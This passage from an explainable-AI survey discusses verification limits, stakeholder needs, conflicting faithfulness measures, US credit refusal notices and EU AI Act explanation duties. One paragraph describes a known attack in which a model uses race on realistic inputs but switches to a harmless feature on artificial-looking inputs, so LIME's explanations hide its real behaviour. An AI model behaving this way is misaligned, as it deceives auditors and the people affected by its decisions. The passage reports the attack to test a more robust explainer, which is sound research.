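| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | every state within set bounds |
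| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | parts of the input space |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | one image, each value changed by at most 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | one image, with changes to one or more pixels |

The largest network has 138 million parameters, but the claims about it concern changes to a single image. Claims about the whole input space appear mainly for tiny networks with few inputs. In the text benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the network of about 4,000 parameters that classifies those numbers.

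Even local claims can take too long to check. In one set of tests on six image classifiers trained specifically to withstand small changes to their inputs, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer. The rate was 14% for one of the classifiers.

The same tests show how proofs and sampling can work together. For one classifier, the software proved for 66.0% of 10,000 test images that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value would produce a wrong label. It ran out of time on another 6.6%, so the true share for these images is between 66.0% and 72.6%. Each proof covers every change of this size to a single image, so extending the 66.0% to new images still requires sampling. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin for 10,000 random images is about 1.4 points.

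Until the 2026 version, the competition's standard format couldn't express a claim that applies the same network twice. Analysts can now state "switching group membership never changes the decision", which compares two runs of one model, or "the surrogate always agrees with the model", which compares two models. Such claims may still be infeasible to prove, especially for a large model.

Verifiers can also have bugs. Two of the benchmarks exist to catch false proofs, one by hiding counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Some tools also use sampling. SobolBox can report a property as proven after a search finds no violation, and its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV has a method that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

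Full access doesn't make the best short explanation easy to find either, according to *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024).

### When the inputs change

A sampling estimate holds only for the distribution the sample came from. As in the toy lending example, agreement can fall when the mix of applicants changes, even if the model and the surrogate stay the same. Sampling more applicants from the old population would not reveal the new agreement rate.

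An analyst who knows how much the population has changed can still put an upper limit on the disagreement rate. If no kind of applicant has become more than five times as common, a rate of 1% can't have risen above 5%. This limit doesn't hold if new kinds of applicants appear, because the old sample contains no information about them.

A dishonest developer can exploit this dependence. Shrotri and colleagues tested CLIME against a known attack in which a model predicts reoffending from race for realistic inputs but switches to a harmless feature when an input looks artificial. LIME's altered copies usually look artificial, so LIME ranked the harmless feature first in all 200 cases. Its explanations can have high fidelity on the altered copies and still be wrong about how the model makes predictions for real people. With samples kept within two feature changes of real records, CLIME ranked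 race first in 60% of cases.

A proof about a region of inputs still holds if some inputs in that region become more or less common, but it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the region. Retraining the model invalidates both proofs and estimates.

An analyst who can still query the model can easily repeat the test on new inputs. But if each monthly test carries a 5% risk of wrongly passing a bad surrogate, the chance of doing so at least once grows over the year. Keeping that chance below 5% across all twelve months, while still ruling out a disagreement rate of 1%, requires 546 inputs per monthly test instead of 299.

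## Which properties matter to whom

Sampling or a proof can show whether a property holds, but someone has to choose the property first. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 100 publications to identify who wants explanations and why. It distinguishes users, developers, affected parties, regulators and deployers, such as a manager who brings a diagnosis system into a hospital. Their reasons range from debugging to informed consent, though most of the publications only assert that explanations help. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues) adds the auditor, who checks whether a model complies with the rules.

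Langer and colleagues point out that people who ask for a fair system may want both fairness and a way to check for it. Explanations mainly help with checking. An accurate explanation of a lender's model can show someone what to fix, but it doesn't make the model fairer by itself. Which inaccuracies do the most harm depends on what the reader does with the explanation.

### Five people with different questions

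A developer whose image classifier does suspiciously well wants to know whether it relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark. If an explanation wrongly includes a feature, she loses the few minutes it takes to alter that feature and rerun the model. If the explanation omits the watermark, the fault may reach users. Omissions are worse for her, so property recall suits her best. She can estimate it by planting known shortcuts in training data and counting how often the method lists them among its top ten features. The limit of ten matters because a method that listed every feature would have perfect recall. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) notes that explanations used for this search need not be complete or even consistent between runs, since a developer can run the method several times.

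A clinician has to decide whether to rely on a diagnosis. She may trust a good system too little and override it, or trust a system too much and accept its mistakes. Suppose an explanation attributes a diagnosis of pneumonia to a shadow on the lung but omits that the model also responded to a label that only the emergency ward's scanner prints. The diagnosis would then seem to rest on sound medical reasoning. If the explanation had instead mentioned the label when the model had not used it, she would probably have checked the diagnosis herself, which is usually less harmful than trusting it wrongly.

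She needs an explanation whose named findings are enough for the diagnosis. Rule precision measures this as the share of patients with the same shadow who get the same diagnosis. The test has to include images from other scanners, because otherwise precision could be high even though the model relies on the label. An accurate explanation may also tell her too little. *Position* gives the example of a heat-map that highlights a breast lesion the radiologist had already found but shows nothing about risk factors or what to do next.

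A refused loan applicant wants to know what to change, or which entry in her record to check for errors. The relevant property is "this application would succeed if that entry were different". As Subhash and colleagues observed, a false suggestion harms her more than a missing one. The appropriate measure is therefore precision, which here means the share of suggested changes that turn the refusal into an approval. The lender can calculate it by running the model on the altered applications. Suggestions also have to be feasible, because she can't make herself ten years younger even if that would have got her the loan.

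An auditor wants to know whether the model breaks a rule, such as "group membership never changes the decision". Missing a violation is the more serious error for her, because it ends the audit, while a false alarm only leads to more tests. Average agreement is therefore a poor measure, and she needs either an upper limit on the share of decisions that change when group membership is switched or a proof that none do. Explanations can help her decide where to look, but Fresz and colleagues expect current methods to find defects, not to prove that there are none.

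A regulator sets the rules for many lenders at once. According to Langer and colleagues, one of the main things regulators want is to identify who is to blame for a mistake. The worst error for this purpose is a false but innocent-sounding reason, because it conceals the real one. A suitable measure is the share of explanations that contain no errors, estimated from a random sample. This is stricter than the share of reasons that are correct. If every refusal letter gives four reasons, 95% of reasons are correct and errors are independent, only about 81% of letters are entirely correct.

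Stakeholders' interests can conflict. Langer and colleagues mention a job candidate who asks why she got a low score on a selection test. An accurate answer might help later candidates game the test. Langer and colleagues conclude that a stakeholder's wish for an explanation still needs a moral or legal justification.

### Three measures with three winners

The choice of measure matters even when people agree on a purpose. Shanklin and colleagues use one small model and one input to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. The input has four features, all present, and the model gives it a score of 20. Removing only the first feature lowers the score by 12, while removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively.

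The table compares three attributions. Infidelity is calculated here by removing one feature at a time. For the other two measures, the named reasons are the two highest-scoring features.

| Attribution scores | Named reasons | Infidelity (low is best) | Sufficiency (low is best) | Comprehensiveness (high is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first, second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second, third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
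| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third, fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution scores best on each measure, and the one with a perfect infidelity score comes last on the other two. This happens mainly because the third and fourth features can partly replace each other. Removing either one lowers the model's score by only 1 or 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 19. Removing features one at a time can't reveal this joint effect. The model's score never rises when features are removed.

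All the numbers in the table are exact, so a larger sample would not settle the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues trace it to the three parts of their faithfulness functional (the comparisons, the scoring rule and the combining rule) and rewrite eight published measures in this form. Some check whether the scores predict changes in the output, while others check whether disturbing the named features changes the output or whether keeping them preserves it. Two measures may also differ in just one part. Comprehensiveness and AOPC, a measure for images, both assess each comparison by the drop in the score, but comprehensiveness removes all the named features at once, while AOPC disturbs regions in order of rank and averages the drops over the steps.

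Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these measures share one idea of faithfulness, that an explanation's claim about the model should be correct, and make it precise in different ways. Part of their evidence is that all eight measures evaluate an explanation using the model's outputs, but this is weak evidence because their framework includes only measures that do so. It excludes the rival idea that a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation. Their other argument, that a list of features doesn't specify what is being claimed about the model, is more convincing. They limit the conclusion to attributions and lists of named features.

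On this view, choosing a measure requires a reason for each of its three parts. Shanklin and colleagues look for those reasons in the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. They try this approach on a type of explanation that US lenders have had to provide for decades.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons". The requirement dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. Under the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system also may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The rules therefore require both precision and recall. The lender doesn't have to explain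 how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose how to select the reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues report that the rules on notices remain in force despite recent changes. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with much else. In April 2026, a final rule removed from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its results. The notice requirement, the official interpretation and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic remain. For someone checking compliance with Regulation B, "approval rates are equal across groups" is therefore less important than before, while "group has no effect" is just as important.

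Notices have two purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so that they could improve their applications or correct errors.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a notice-writing procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later tried to patent. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and uses Shapley values to assign each factor a share of the difference in predicted risk between the applicant and an approved reference profile. The notice names the factors with the highest Shapley values.

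#### The reference profile

The legal setting supports comparing a refused applicant with a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, and applicants need to know what would have been enough. Suppose an applicant has six years of credit history and uses 80% of her credit limit, while borderline approved applicants average seven years and 40%. Her heavy borrowing is then the obvious reason for the refusal. If the lender instead compared her with someone who has 25 years of history and uses 30%, the notice might list her short history first, even though one more year would bring it up to the borderline average.

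The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference at the threshold, but the published illustration uses a favorable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. One compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend, and the other uses the average of all applicants. So a reference near the threshold is well justified but not required.

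#### Factors that act together

The law gives less guidance when factors interact. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy borrowing together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally, giving credit history and borrowing 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the borrowing figure alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either named factor.

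If this applicant were 3.5 points over the limit, an error in the borrowing figure would be the whole reason for her refusal, and nothing in the notice would prompt her to check it. Correcting the late payments alone would not get her the loan.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. Suppose the lender adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of it to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting doesn't determine how to treat interactions. A lender that uses Shapley values would have to argue that dividing up joint effects serves the applicant, and the usual mathematical arguments for them don't show this.

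The problem doesn't arise for a traditional scorecard that adds up points. In such a scorecard, each factor's Shapley value equals the effect of changing that factor alone, so both rankings are the same. The rules date from a time when lenders used simple scoring methods like this, which may be why the rules didn't need to specify how to rank the factors.

### The right to explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, so that the person can contest the outcome. The right covers uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and education. The Act exempts only one of its listed high-risk areas, critical infrastructure.

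The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can already rely on Article 86 or must wait until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

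The Act doesn't specify a measure of fidelity. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, derived the properties that explanations need from the text and aims of its provisions:

| Property of the explanation | Article 86: people affected | Articles 13–14: instructions and human oversight | Article 11: technical documentation |
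|---|---|---|---|
| No false reasons | required | preferable | required |
| No missing reasons | required | required | required |
| Covers the model's full reasoning | not required | to a reasonable extent | required |
| Stable under small changes | required | required | required |
| Hard to manipulate | partly required | required | required |
| Names few features | required | not required | not required |

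In the human oversight column, avoiding missing reasons takes priority over avoiding false ones, which fits the clinician's situation. A refused applicant is entitled to an explanation with neither missing nor false reasons, but only a short one about her own case.

Sovrano and colleagues then rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property, based on published evaluations. ChatGPT produced first estimates, and the researchers ended up changing all of them. For each provision, they calculated a weighted average within each group of properties and then averaged the groups. These are the best results for Article 86, on a scale up to 1:

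| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules chosen with the help of SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is hard to reconcile with Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem about what readers can infer from SHAP values. If SHAP's two ratings for faithfulness were 3 instead of 5, its total would fall to 0.67, slightly below that of Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights and found that the ranking hardly changed, but they didn't vary the ratings.

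Averaging also lets Anchors rank second despite having the lowest possible rating for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues read Article 86 as requiring. Its short rules make up for this in the total, but a short explanation doesn't excuse a lender from a separate legal duty. Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores don't prove compliance and are meaningful only for comparing the methods they rated.

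#### Duties outside the AI Act

Other areas of law require different properties, as Fresz and colleagues show for European and German law. Their first case is a company director who follows a model's advice. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that directors who rely on an outside expert must check whether the advice is plausible, and Fresz and colleagues apply the same standard to models. The director must be able to spot wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions, which she cannot do if the explanation describes reasoning other than the model's. She also needs to know how confident the model is and how reliable the explanation is.

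They argue that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already implied a right to explanation for people who receive a decision. The purpose of this right is to let people object to a decision and find out how to get a different one. A statement such as "with five years in your job, you would have got the loan" helps someone get a different decision but reveals little about how the model reached the original one, so they recommend adding feature scores. Confidence estimates would also be useful, but they could help an attacker work out whose data the developer used for training.

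Product safety and liability law concerns the whole model. For a manufacturer that wants to show its product has no defects, Fresz and colleagues recommend explanations of the whole model or, better, a model simple enough to read.

They consider accuracy essential in all three areas. Since most methods can't guarantee it, they accept agreement between methods as a substitute, while acknowledging that methods can agree and still be wrong. How strong this evidence is depends on the methods. The impossibility theorem covers both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, for example, so both can mislead a reader in the same way. Agreement with a method that works differently, or with a direct test on altered inputs, would be better evidence.

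### One standard measure or several

*Position* argues that researchers should specify what an explanation is for, who will use it and which properties it needs before they develop more methods. The paper uses a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's classification, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined any goal of explanation. In a hand check of 25 answers, 88% matched the model's.

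The paper also reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The sample is small and the participants volunteered, so the percentages are rough. But the participants had used 40 different methods between them, which supports the complaint that people lack guidance in choosing one.

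*Position* rejects a single universal benchmark because tasks and readers differ too much. It proposes treating each automated measure as a hypothesis to test. For example, researchers who want to use stability or a faithfulness score to evaluate explanations for debugging should first show that explanations with better scores help people find more bugs. The measure can then replace some, but not all, of the expensive studies with human participants.

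The main argument for one standard measure is that it makes results comparable. If every lender uses a different measure, neither a regulator nor a customer can tell whose explanations are better. A standard also makes it harder to pick a flattering score. In the example with three winners, three providers could each choose a different attribution and truthfully report that theirs is the most faithful on a published measure.

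One argument in *Position* unintentionally supports the case for a standard measure. Some researchers expect trial and error to produce sound theory in explainability, as it has begun to in deep learning. *Position* replies that deep learning had benchmarks and measurable gains in accuracy to show which methods worked, while explainability has no such signal. A supporter of a standard measure could answer that a shared benchmark is the obvious way to create one.

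A benchmark helps only if a better score means a more useful explanation. A standard based on fidelity error would often have favored LIME in Koriche and colleagues' experiments, even for an applicant who needs reliable reasons. Once a standard exists, developers also have an incentive to improve the score whether or not the explanations get better.

Asking providers to specify their own properties doesn't prevent flattering choices either, because a provider can write the specification after seeing the results. Shanklin and colleagues want providers to publish the specification with its justification, which at least exposes a poor choice to criticism. Fixing a measure for each use before anyone runs the test would be safer. All lenders' refusal notices would then have to pass the same test, and diagnostic systems a different one. This would keep most of the comparability without assuming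 that applicants and clinicians need the same thing.

Someone with authority over all the providers would have to set such a test, including the reference profile and the treatment of interactions. Nobody has done so for US refusal notices, and each lender chooses its own method for selecting the reasons it gives.
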